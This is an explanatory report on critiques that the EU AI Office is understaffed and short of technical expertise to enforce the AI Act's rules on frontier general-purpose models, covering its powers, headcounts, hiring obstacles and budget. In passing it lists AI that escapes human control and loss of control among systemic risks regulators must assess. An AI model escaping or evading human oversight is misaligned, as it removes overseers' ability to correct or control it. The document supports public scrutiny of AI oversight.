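# The critique that the EU AI Office lacks the capacity to enforce its rules on frontier AI models

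## What the AI Office must enforce, and how many people it has

Critics in the European Parliament, think tanks and campaign groups argue that the EU's AI Office has too few staff to supervise the companies that build the most capable AI models, and too few with the technical expertise to examine those models.

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, and sits within its digital department, DG CONNECT. The main law it enforces is the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. Much of the Act deals with AI systems, meaning finished products such as software that sorts job applications, and national authorities do most of the enforcement for these. But only the Commission enforces the rules for the general-purpose models on which many of those products run, as Marcelin (2026) explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research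 service. No national regulator can take over if the AI Office falls behind, so a staff shortage there affects the whole EU.

### The models and what their providers owe

A general-purpose AI (GPAI) model is one that can competently perform many different tasks and that developers can build into many different products. The full definition, on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* page, excludes models still in research or prototyping that have not reached the market. Marcelin's examples are OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3. A GPAI model's provider is the company that develops it and places it on the EU market.

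Some of these models fall into a stricter category, GPAI models with systemic risk, which is the Act's closest equivalent to the everyday term "frontier model". A model belongs there if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, independent experts who advise the AI Office. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, the law presumes that a model has high impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is one elementary calculation, such as multiplying two numbers, so the count roughly measures the computing used to train a model.

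A provider may challenge the presumption by trying to show from the model's actual capabilities that it poses no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also change the threshold as the technology develops. Providers must notify the Commission themselves within two weeks after a model meets the condition or it becomes known that it will, according to Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act* page.

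Article 53 requires every GPAI provider to document technical information about its model and supply it to the authorities and to downstream providers, the companies that build products on top of the model. Providers must also have a copyright policy and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 also requires providers to evaluate the model and to assess and reduce large-scale risks, among other duties. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists cyberattacks, incidents with chemical, biological or nuclear material, the manipulation of people, damage to fundamental rights and AI that escapes human control among these risks.

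An official can check compliance with much of Article 53 by reading documents. Compliance with Article 55 is harder to check. To judge whether a company has properly tested its model for, say, the ability to carry out a cyberattack, an official has to understand the test and may have to run another one. Much of the argument about technical staff is based on this difference.

The Act states these duties in general terms, and the Code of Practice supplies the detail. The code, published in 2025, is voluntary, and signatories can use it to demonstrate compliance. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, as Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta has not signed. Not signing brings no fine in itself, but Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power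 Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, cites Commission guidelines saying that non-signatories can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. This extra scrutiny also takes up the Office's time.

### From a request for documents to a fine

The Commission's mildest formal power is to request information. *Article 91*, as published by the European Commission, allows it to demand the documentation that a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, plus any other information the Commission needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers. The Scientific Panel can also ask the Commission to send a request if the panel needs the information for its work.

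If the documents are not enough to settle the matter, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. *Article 92*, from the same European Commission site, also allows an evaluation to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The Office must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The Commission may then request access to the model through an API (the interface that lets outside software use it) or by other technical means, including its source code. It may also appoint independent experts to do the testing, so the Office does not have to employ every specialist itself.

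The extent of that access was unsettled until 20 July, two weeks before the powers began, when the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) defined it broadly. It may include the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine its behaviour), the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging, so that the company cannot watch what the evaluators try. On paper, this allows much deeper testing than an ordinary customer could do, but using it requires people who know how to work with model weights.

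The next step is corrective measures. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with the rules, to reduce a risk where an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, or, as the strongest measure, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during talks with the Office, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation also lets the Commission take interim measures before formal proceedings open, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and an apparent infringement.

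The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the Commission's *Article 101* page. Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and in setting the amount it must take account of commitments the provider has made under a code of practice.

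The 3% ceiling also applies to providers that refuse information or model access. Article 101 lists refused or misleading information and refused access alongside breaches of the substantive rules, and sets the same ceiling for all of them. Christoph incorrectly reports a lower maximum for these refusals, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, a law firm's guide, places the 1% figure in Article 99(5), which concerns wrong information given to national authorities and to notified bodies, the organisations that assess high-risk systems.

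A company that breaks its duties as a GPAI provider faces a maximum fine of 3% of turnover. Some sources, such as Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, mention 7% when describing the Office's work on the Code of Practice, but that maximum, or €35 million if higher, applies to prohibited practices. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine of these, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images.

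Fining a company is slow because the Commission must first send preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a written reply, and open its file to the company's outside lawyers and experts while protecting other firms' business secrets. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Enforcement requires machine learning engineers to evaluate models and lawyers to prepare fines that survive in court, and a shortage of either would delay a case.

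### A year of duties without powers, then extra work

GPAI providers have had to comply with the Act since 2 August 2025, with special rules for models already on the market by then, but the Commission's enforcement powers began only a year later, on 2 August 2026. During that year, the AI Office received information from providers and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with them. The European Commission's page *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these dialogues as "a first tool of choice" even after August 2026 and reserves the formal powers for cases in which dialogue is not enough. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026.

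The Office's task grew just as its powers began. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The amended *Article 75*, in the European Commission's text, makes the AI Office the only enforcer for AI systems whose maker, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying GPAI model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. The Office is also the only enforcer for AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities remain responsible for some areas, such as AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws and certain systems that police forces, border agencies and banks provide.

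Several specific jobs come with that role:

- The Office receives reports of serious incidents from providers of high-risk systems in this group and passes them to the national authority concerned.
- It is responsible for checking those high-risk systems before they reach the market where the Act calls for an outside assessment, although notified bodies carry out the checks on its behalf and the provider pays.
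- When a national authority asks it to look into a suspected infringement, it has four months at most to reply whether it will act.

According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the Office may also carry out on-site inspections and run an EU-level sandbox, a supervised setting where companies can try out AI systems.

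The Office will take on this work in stages. The same amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and, for AI inside regulated products, to 2 August 2028, so most of the incident reports and pre-market checks should come later. The rules on prohibited practices and on telling people when they are dealing with AI already apply, and the Office must enforce them for the systems in its remit alongside its work on models.

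### The headcount

The AI Office has six units, a scientific adviser and an adviser for international affairs. Two of the units do most of the enforcing. The Regulation and Compliance unit (A2) interprets the law and handles investigations and sanctions. The AI Safety unit (A3) identifies systemic risks in the most capable models and looks for ways to reduce them.

The other four units do different work. According to EUbusiness, a news site on EU affairs, one funds research in AI and robotics, another pursues international projects in areas such as weather modelling and cancer diagnosis, and a third coordinates AI strategy and encourages companies to adopt the technology. The fourth covers health and life science, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office* page.

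In January 2024, before the Act was final, the Commission planned for about 100 people, 20 from inside the Commission and 80 from elsewhere, as Kroet reported in *Commission's staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals*. By May the announced number had risen to more than 140, which the Office was due to have when it began work on 16 June (Law Society Gazette, *EU's AI office to employ more than 140*, 2024). It opened with far fewer. In December 2024 the German MEP Axel Voss, who had helped negotiate the Act, counted about 85 staff, only around 30 of them working specifically on the AI Act (Voss (2024), in *Getting serious about AI rules*).

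The office then grew steadily, but more slowly than planned. Kroet (2025) reported in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* that it had 100 staff in May 2025 and a target of 140 by the end of the year. A few months later, Transformer reported more than 125 staff, with another 35 due by December. The Commission did not confirm a figure above 140 until June 2026, when Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, answered a question from an MEP. Pisonero Hernández reported her reply in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

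| Date | AI Office total | Part working on enforcement or the AI Act | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | about 100 (plan) | no figure | Kroet |
| May 2024 | more than 140 (announcement) | no figure | Law Society Gazette |
| December 2024 | about 85 | about 30 on the AI Act | Voss |
| May 2025 | 100 | no figure | Kroet |
| Autumn 2025 | more than 125 | no figure | Transformer |
| June 2026 | more than 140 | over 40 in AI Safety | Pisonero Hernández |
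| July 2026 | 145 | 34 in Regulation and Compliance, 38 in AI Safety | Soares |

The July 2026 row is the best to use because it comes from a Commission official, dates from the week the powers took effect, and breaks the total down by unit. The Office's own web page is unreliable for this figure, since it still gave "more than 125" after an update that mentions events of May 2026.

Reports of the AI Safety unit's size differ by a few people. Virkkunen's reply in June put it at over 40, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave 36 on 28 July, and the official who spoke to Soares gave 38 two days later. The figures probably differ because people join and leave, and because one count may include trainees or staff on loan from national governments where another does not. The difference between 36 and 40 is too small to matter to the dispute. Stan's headline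 is misleading, though, because it presents 36 people as the whole enforcement team and leaves out the lawyers in Regulation and Compliance.

McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, wrote of an expansion by 38 people. These are additional posts that the Commission has proposed, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. The AI Safety unit already has 38 people, a coincidence that has added to the confusion.

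The total of 145 overstates the number of people working on enforcement, since it includes people who fund research or promote AI. The two enforcement units have 34 and 38 people, which together make 72, or just under half of the staff. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that has urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement, which is close to the size of either unit alone.

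Even 72 probably overstates how many people supervise frontier models, because Regulation and Compliance must also interpret the rest of the AI Act, and the Omnibus has given the Office a class of finished products to monitor. If Voss's figure of 30 people in December 2024 covered roughly the same group, the enforcement staff has more than doubled since then, while the Office as a whole has grown by about 70%.

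## The case that the Office is too small and short of expertise

### Headcount against workload

Voss set the critics' highest staffing target in the December 2024 article that counted about 30 people working on the AI Act. He asked for more than 200 staff in the two enforcement units by the end of 2025. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives a combined 71 for the same two units at the start of August 2026, one fewer than the official gave Soares. Seven months after Voss's deadline, the units had a little over a third of the staff he wanted. If the Commission fills the 40 or so extra posts it expects in 2027, they will have just over half.

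Voss seems to have taken the figure of 200 from the team that enforces the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. He did not calculate it by adding up tasks. Virkkunen had promised that the DSA team would reach 200 people by the end of 2025, and Voss wanted "the same ambition" for AI. The team is a useful benchmark because it also belongs to the Commission and deals with some of the world's largest technology companies. But its size is not evidence of how many people it takes to supervise an AI model. On that point Voss argued only in general terms that most of the staff should work on the most advanced models, because the Office has to understand every systemic risk, the market and the law while keeping pace with the technology.

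He also complained that the Commission seemed to be spreading the 80 extra staff it had promised for the AI Act across the whole Office, including its work on international coordination and AI for societal good. He saw the Office's delays as signs of strain. Companies had waited months for the template for summarising training content, and the Commission had opened a consultation on prohibited practices only three months before the ban took effect. But delays can have other causes. When the Code of Practice missed its deadline of 2 May 2025, an official told Kroet that participants had asked for longer consultations. The process was open to about 1,000 participants.

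The think tank Pour Demain has set a target of at least 160 staff for supervising GPAI models by 2030. Christoph reported this in May 2026, along with Pour Demain's finding that the Office's projected staff and budget look inadequate for the enforcement ahead. Christoph does not explain how Pour Demain reached 160 or which staff it counts. "GPAI supervision" might mean the AI Safety unit alone, or it might include some of the lawyers in Regulation and Compliance, so 160 cannot safely be compared with either 38 or 72. Transformer also gives a figure of 160, but for the planned size of the whole Office at the end of 2025.

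The Office's workload is a better argument that it is too small than either target. By spring 2024 the Commission had identified 64 deliverables for the Office, according to Digital Watch's *Leadership vacancy stalls EU AI office development*, and by autumn 2025 Transformer counted well over 100 responsibilities. These totals are a poor guide to how many staff the Office needs, because they combine guidelines that it writes once with ongoing duties.

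The Office's continuing duties matter more. By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed the Code of Practice, and supervising the frontier companies among them requires regular contact. Politis reports that the Office has since opened separate complaint channels for citizens and businesses, for whistleblowers, and for downstream providers worried about the models they build on. Staff have to read these complaints, and engineers will have to assess some of them.

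Staff must also cover very different fields. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026) says Commission guidance names four systemic risks. If the AI Safety unit divided its 36 to 40 people evenly, each risk would get nine or ten. They would have to cover every provider, and some would be managers or assistants. Specialists also cannot easily stand in for one another. Someone who can tell whether a hacking test was rigorous may not know whether a model's advice would help a person grow a dangerous virus.

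Five MEPs from several political groups, Voss among them, wrote to the Commission on 18 May 2026 that the Office's resources did not seem to match "the scale and complexity of its foreseen tasks". A New York Times article from September, based on more than 20 interviews, reported that staffing and budget limits had hampered enforcement, according to a summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

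Outside evaluators may not relieve much of this pressure, because the pool qualified to assess frontier models is even smaller than the unit's staff, according to Christoph. He notes that the DSA team had an easier start, with more people to draw on and direct experience from years of EU competition cases.

### Why the Office struggles to recruit

Extra posts help only if the Office can fill them with people who understand the models. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher who used to work at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, gave Transformer two examples of rules that need such people, one that sets a threshold for training compute and one that specifies what an auditor must be able to check. A lawyer can draft either rule, but it will not work as intended unless someone involved knows in detail how companies train and deploy models.

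Transformer's 2025 investigation is the fullest account of the obstacles to hiring these experts. The critics it quotes include Risto Uuk, head of EU policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce risks from powerful technologies. Transformer discloses that its publisher receives donations from the institute.

Pay is the most obvious obstacle. Job notices in 2025 offered between about $55,000 and $120,000, and light taxation makes EU salaries worth more than they look. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who played a key role in the AI Act, said that people in almost any other sector would consider these good salaries, but that they "don't compete" with what AI experts earn. Technical staff at the top AI companies can easily get packages worth more than a million dollars, and a few get hundreds of millions. A company can keep raising its offer to a particular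 engineer, but the Commission's rigid pay scales leave it little room to do the same, according to András Baneth, a public affairs consultant who specialises in EU staffing.

Nationality narrows the field further. Kroet reports that, according to the Commission, EU rules let it employ people from outside the EU under certain conditions if the service needs them, so Transformer overstates the restriction when it reports that everyone who works for the Commission must be an EU citizen. The Commission cited these rules in 2023 to defend its choice of Fiona Scott Morton, an American, as chief economist, a post that would have given her a say in penalties for large technology companies. She withdrew after a backlash from critics including the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The Commission could therefore legally hire an American engineer, but it would risk the same reaction, especially in an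 office that can fine American companies. It said that it would prefer a European as lead scientific adviser.

The Office also faces pressure to balance its staff among the EU's 27 nationalities. Baneth doubts that any formal rule requires this and thinks "an implicit political desire" for a range of perspectives is more likely. An informal expectation can still hinder hiring, for example if recruiters hesitate over a strong candidate because the Office already has many people from the same country. Transformer reports that this pressure and the citizenship rule have together slowed hiring and shrunk the pool of candidates.

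Candidates who clear these hurdles then wait months. Some take other jobs in the meantime, according to Uuk. The Commission recruited 27 technology specialists in two hiring rounds in March and July 2024. But according to Voss, it didn't publish its first call for legal and policy staff until that December, eight months before the duties for GPAI providers began.

Siddhi Pal, a senior policy researcher at the think tank Interface, said that even if the Office could hire more people, there are very few AI experts with European nationality. Many of them move to the United States for higher pay, and others choose cities such as London, Paris or Amsterdam over Brussels. Baneth similarly said that it takes a long time to find people with niche expertise who are EU citizens and willing to live in Brussels. If they are right, funding another hundred posts would bring in lawyers and policy staff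 much sooner than people who can evaluate a frontier model.

The Office has nonetheless made some strong appointments. The AI Safety unit's first member was Jan Brauner, a researcher from the University of Oxford and the research organisation RAND. Simon Möller came from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK AI Security Institute. Virkkunen said in the June 2026 reply reported by Pisonero Hernández that most of the unit has a technical background, particularly in cybersecurity. Cybersecurity skills should help with the risk of AI hacking, but much less with biological attacks or manipulation. A technical background also does not necessarily include experience of building or testing frontier models, which is the expertise the critics have in mind.

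### Two senior posts left empty

Complaints about the Office's leadership began before it started work. Digital Watch reports that two months after the European Parliament passed the AI Act, the Commission had not named anyone to run the Office, and three MEPs were unhappy with how it was recruiting staff and choosing leaders.

Two posts especially important to the Office's technical work stayed empty for much longer. The AI Safety unit had no permanent head from June 2024 until December 2025, when Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, reported that the Commission had filled the post. The post of lead scientific adviser, who guides the Office's scientific approach to GPAI and particularly model testing, took even longer to fill. The Commission advertised it in November and December 2024 and received dozens of applications, but was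 still recruiting in May 2025, when Kroet wrote about the delay. The post was still vacant when Delescluse took over the AI Safety unit. By the start of August 2026, Alessandro Abate, a professor at the University of Oxford, had the job, according to Politis.

Dozens of people applied, which suggests that lack of interest was not the main reason for the delay of well over a year, although Kroet does not report how many applicants were qualified.

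The strongest criticism of how the Commission handled these posts came from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, written when the Office was a little over 100 days old, Petropoulos and Reddel argued that the adviser would influence whom the Office hired and how it worked. Without a well-qualified leader, they wrote, the Office would struggle to attract other scientists. They urged the Commission not to appoint one of its own officials, because the EU institutions were very unlikely to already employ an AI scientist of the right standing.

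Critics cited the British and American AI safety institutes, which had both made it a performance target to hire people with experience at frontier companies. In less than three months, the British institute had recruited staff with more than 50 years of combined experience at such companies. In a similar time, the American institute had appointed Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, as head of AI safety.

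Petropoulos and Reddel also questioned the Office's design because it has to promote AI, keep it safe and regulate it, aims that often conflict. Some people suspected that the Commission's internal rules kept the Office from bringing in outside scientists. If so, they argued, the Office might have to focus on regulation and leave the development of trustworthy AI to a new research body modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

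Abate's appointment meets their main demand, because he is an academic from outside the EU institutions, and it shows that the Commission can hire such a scientist for a senior role. Delescluse is further from what they wanted, since Bertuzzi describes his background as two decades in digital policy. That experience may suit the job well, because the head of the AI Safety unit has to run evaluations that will stand up to a legal challenge and can rely on Abate and the unit's specialists for much of the science. But someone with a policy background is unlikely to attract engineers from frontier companies the way Petropoulos and Reddel hoped a leading scientist would.

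The appointments also came late. Both posts were empty while independent experts drafted the Code of Practice, when the first duties for GPAI providers took effect, and during most of the Office's growth to its present size. If a respected scientist makes it easier to recruit others, the Office lacked that help when it was hiring fastest. Its leadership did not settle immediately either. Bertuzzi mentions another departure in late 2025 and expected further changes.

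### The comparison with the UK

Critics often compare the Office with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models but does not enforce a law. In December 2024 Voss compared the institute's whole staff, which he put at over 150, with the 30 or so people at the AI Office who worked on the AI Act. He concluded that a single country had five times the EU's capacity for AI oversight. The comparison is partly reasonable because the institute works only on advanced AI, but many of its staff are not technical.

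In August 2025, UK AISI said that it employed around 250 people, about 90 of them technical. The Office's AI Safety unit had 38 people in July 2026. Even if all 38 were technical experts, that would be less than half the number UK AISI reported a year earlier.

The funding gap is of a similar size. UK AISI started with £100 million and the AI Office with €46.5 million, according to Centre for Future Generations figures that Transformer cites. Transformer does not give the period for either sum, so the comparison is only approximate.

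The two bodies do different jobs, however. UK AISI has no law that requires companies to test their models, so it designs and runs its own tests. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them, so the Office can spend much of its time checking tests that others have paid for and run, which should take fewer engineers. But the Office also needs staff to investigate companies and defend its fines in court, and UK AISI does not. Uuk pointed out that UK AISI may have many people working only on advanced models even though it is not a regulator, and found it "hard to understand" why the EU was so much less ambitious.

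Hiring rules explain part of the gap. UK AISI says it can hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical roles, and it can pay more than typical civil service jobs. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that it could act like one of the "great startups within government" because its founders had freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy. Its recruits include Geoffrey Irving from DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. The institute presumably cannot match those companies' pay either, so its success suggests that a public body can attract some of their staff if it hires quickly and from a wide enough pool of candidates.

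For the same reason, the British numbers are a poor measure of what the Commission could have achieved under its existing rules. The promised DSA team of 200 is better evidence, because it shows that the Commission planned a large enforcement team when it gave the task priority. But recruiting for platform regulation is probably easier, because it depends less on people who could work at a frontier AI company.

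The AI Office and UK AISI also compete for some of the same experts. Grosse-Holz left UK AISI for the AI Office, but at least two members of the Office moved to UK AISI in 2025, according to public LinkedIn posts that Transformer found.

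## How the Commission answers

Virkkunen answered the complaint about capacity in June 2026, in a parliamentary reply to Piotr Müller, a Polish MEP from the conservative ECR group. Müller had asked how many officials worked on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on them. Pisonero Hernández reports that the question followed revelations about Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. Virkkunen gave the figures of more than 140 staff and over 40 in the AI Safety unit. She also said that from August 2026 providers would have to answer requests for information and, where necessary, give access to their models.

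Compulsory access is the strongest part of this answer. Before August, EU bodies could examine a model only if the company cooperated. Anthropic had offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos, but it was not obliged to. A small team that can demand a model's weights may learn more than a larger one that has to ask for them. UK AISI, for example, has more engineers but no legal right to demand access. Still, the power is of little use unless the AI Safety unit has staff available to use it.

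Virkkunen's staff figures are weaker evidence because they show how many people the Office has, not how many it needs. Seven months earlier, when it proposed the Digital Omnibus, the Commission had given a view on how many the Office needs.

### The 53, 38 and 40 posts

In the financial statement accompanying its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal that led to the Office's extra duties, the European Commission wrote that current staff levels were "only sufficient for the current scope of supervision". It thought it had enough staff for its existing work but none to spare for the additional AI systems it was about to supervise. It did not show how it had judged current staffing to be sufficient, and it had not then used its enforcement powers on any GPAI provider.

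The Commission estimated that the extra duties would take 53 full-time staff. It planned to find 15 of them inside the Office: five contract staff with legal and procedural expertise, five officials, three people to set up and run the sandbox, and two to manage IT tools. The other 38 would be new. About two weeks earlier, Bertuzzi (2025) had reported in *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* that the Office planned to hire another 53 people, which overstates the growth by 15.

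The 38 posts in the July 2026 reports are the same ones the Commission referred to in November. The number matches, and Soares quotes the Commission's November statement that it needed the staff to "efficiently exercise the new enforcement tasks".

The posts advertised for 2027 are probably the same as the 38. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invites applications for about 40 contract posts, mainly in the two enforcement units. Both sets of posts are for enforcing the AI Act and depend on the 2027 budget, and the Commission had also planned to fill most of the 38 with contract staff. It has not said that the posts are the same, so a few of the 40 may be separate. But the plan is almost certainly for about 40 new staff, not the 131 reached by adding 53, 38 and 40.

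If all 38 recruits joined the two enforcement units and nobody left, those units would grow from 72 people to 110, and the whole Office from 145 to 183. The Commission has said only that it will recruit "primarily" for these units, so the figure of 110 is an assumption. Even then, the Office would not have 38 more people working on frontier models, because the Commission justified the posts by the new work on AI systems, such as examining training data and supervising real-world tests.

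The Commission argues that this work and the supervision of models support each other. When one company makes both the model and the product, officials can use what they learn about one to assess the other. Central supervision also means national authorities don't have to look for specialists they struggle to hire. The job advertisement fits this argument, because the first task it lists for technology specialists is to develop and run evaluations of GPAI models. The overlap should be large for a product like ChatGPT but will be smaller for AI systems inside large online platforms, where the underlying model may come from a different company.

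Recruitment seems to be running late. In November 2025 the Commission set aside €2.6 million for contract staff and seconded national experts to work on the new duties for six months of 2026, and €6.3 million for 2027. By July 2026 it was still describing the 38 posts as a proposal. The delay does less harm than it might have, because much of the extra work will not start until December 2027.

### The 2027 budget

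At the end of July, the EU had not yet agreed the budget, and people could still apply for the advertised jobs until 8 September. Some news reports at the time, including ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), treated the new staff as already on their way.

The budget then went through the usual bargaining. In September the Council, which represents the national governments, proposed cutting €1 billion from the Commission's draft, and the Parliament's budget committee voted to reverse every cut, according to *The European Union's budget for 2027* (2026), a briefing from EPRS, the Parliament's research service. The two sides reached a deal on 11 November; EPRS's *Budgetary procedure 2027* (2026) gives the terms. Parliament approved it later that month by 406 votes to 184, according to The Brussels Times' *EU boosts 2027 budget to €211.5b, with key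 research, energy focus* (2026). The final budget allows €199.7 billion in new spending commitments, down from €199.9 billion in the Commission's draft.

These totals do not show whether the 38 posts have funding. The Commission planned to pay for them by moving about €6 million from the AI spending of Digital Europe, an EU technology programme, to the programme's support budget. This does not require a larger EU budget, so the funding is more likely to be approved. The negotiators also protected similar spending elsewhere. The Council of the European Union's *Joint text on the general budget of the European Union* (2026) gives four administrative budgets for research programmes the full amount in the Commission's draft, although the Council had wanted to cut one of them from €89.7 million to €77.4 million.

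Both are reasons to expect the money for the AI Office survived, but neither confirms it. The Commission has also reserved the right to postpone or stop the recruitment, so the 38 posts are best counted as planned until people start work in them.

The Commission also has to find the right people. Its advertisement lists many of the skills that critics say the Office lacks, such as evaluating models, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and expertise in biological risks or manipulation. But it also includes roles for lawyers, paralegals and operations staff, and does not specify how many of the 40 posts each group will get, so the number of engineers hired could vary widely.

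It also keeps several of the obstacles to hiring. Applicants must be EU citizens, even though the Commission is free to recruit from outside the EU for these posts. They must also know two EU languages and pass a selection test. The first contract lasts one year and can be extended to a total of six years at most. An academic might accept these terms for the chance to examine frontier models, but few people are likely to leave a secure job at an AI company for them.

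### Experts outside the Office

The Commission can draw on experts outside the AI Office. The Scientific Panel has 60 members, more than the AI Safety unit has staff. But the Commission describes the panel as an advisory body, and the panel supports national authorities as well as the Office. It first met only shortly before the enforcement powers began. Adding its members to the 72 people in the enforcement units would therefore be misleading.

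The panel may be most useful for spotting dangers that the Office has missed, because its members can follow research in their own fields. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the Commission may use its powers to investigate an alert from the panel, but it does not have to.

ENISA offers narrower help. According to Pisonero Hernández, it supports DG CONNECT and the department's cybersecurity unit. That unit is not one of the six in the AI Office, so the help probably reaches the AI Safety unit indirectly. ENISA's specialists could help officials judge whether a company has properly tested its model's hacking abilities, and access to Mythos would give those specialists direct experience of a frontier model. But the AI Safety unit is already strongest in cybersecurity.

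To assess risks from biological weapons or the manipulation of users, the Commission may have to rely more on the independent experts it can appoint to evaluate a model. It still has to find qualified people who are independent of the company, from the small pool that Christoph describes.

None of these outsiders can make enforcement decisions. An outside expert can test a model and report that it gives useful advice on making a weapon, but only the European Commission can fine the provider or order it to reduce the risk. Commission officials also have to choose the expert, agree on the test and defend the result if the provider challenges it in court. Outside help therefore saves more work for the Office's engineers than for its lawyers, and the Office still needs engineers who can judge whether a test is good.

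### Why providers do the first round of work

The Commission's best argument for managing with a small office is that the AI Act makes companies do most of the testing. Officials can start from the companies' results, ask about gaps, and test a model themselves only if the answers leave serious doubts.

The small number of companies also helps. Touzet of SaferAI thinks the Office should concentrate its limited staff on the few providers that develop the most capable models. She suggests it could start with cyber risks, but warns against ignoring biological risks or loss of control just because nothing visible has gone wrong yet. Soares names eight large companies in connection with the Code of Practice, including Meta, which has not signed it. If the AI Safety unit divided its 38 people evenly among them, each company would get about five, enough to read its safety documents closely but probably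 not to repeat many of its tests.

This approach depends on companies reporting fully and honestly on their own models, which critics doubt they will always do.

The Code of Practice reduces the Office's work further, because the Commission expects to ask signatories for less information than other providers. This is probably because officials already know which measures a signatory has committed to, so they can go straight to checking whether it has carried them out. A company that has not signed may comply in its own way, so officials first have to find out what it does and decide whether that is enough.

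The Office saves the most time if the companies with the most capable models sign the code, and most of the large ones have. Meta has not, so officials have to do the longer check on everything. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, so they can use the code to judge its safety measures but not its copyright policy. Signing does not protect a company from investigation or fines, and the Office still has to examine at least some signatories in detail to know whether they are keeping their promises.

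## Where the two sides part, and what enforcement has shown so far

### How many people the task needs

Touzet wants the Office to act early and concentrate on a few providers. She told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably "set the tone for years", and that regulators should not wait for a major incident. SaferAI was one of the organisations behind a July 2026 open letter urging the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve". The signatories argued that the rules would be credible only if the Commission imposed penalties when warranted.

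This argument relies on deterrence. One well-prepared case against a leading company shows the others what the Commission expects, and some of them may then improve their practices without being investigated. On this view, the Office needs enough staff to run a few cases well. That could be far fewer than the 160 or 200 staff that other critics want, though Touzet gave Soares no figure.

The Commission's experience with the DSA gives her some support. The DSA's duties for the largest online platforms began to apply in August 2023. Christoph recounts that within months the Commission opened formal proceedings against X, then against TikTok, AliExpress, Meta and others. None of these led to a fine in the first year. Christoph thinks they changed companies' behaviour anyway, because platforms that might have treated the law as a formality saw the Commission demand information and publish preliminary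 findings. That is plausible, but he gives no examples.

The DSA team opened those cases well before it was due to reach its promised 200 people. But it had more staff than the AI Office has, and its first cases were probably easier to start. The Commission suspected X of deceptive interface design and of failures in content moderation and transparency reporting, and an investigator can see much of that by using the platform. But an investigator can't tell from a chatbot's answers whether its developer has protected the model against theft. The DSA precedent therefore supports opening cases early, but it is a poor guide to how many engineers the AI Office needs to finish one.

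People who want the Office to set priorities also disagree about what those should be. In *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Bertuzzi, 2026), Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, says the Commission must not spend all its enforcement resources on cyberattacks and loss of control, and wants it to examine risks to fundamental rights and society too. Voss told Bertuzzi he hoped the Office, given its "lack of capacities", would avoid "niche concerns" and follow the priorities of the Commission's platform regulators.

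The Office could satisfy both Touzet and Lazaro Cabrera by examining a few providers for every kind of risk. But this would save less work than it seems to, because the Office would still need specialists in every risk.

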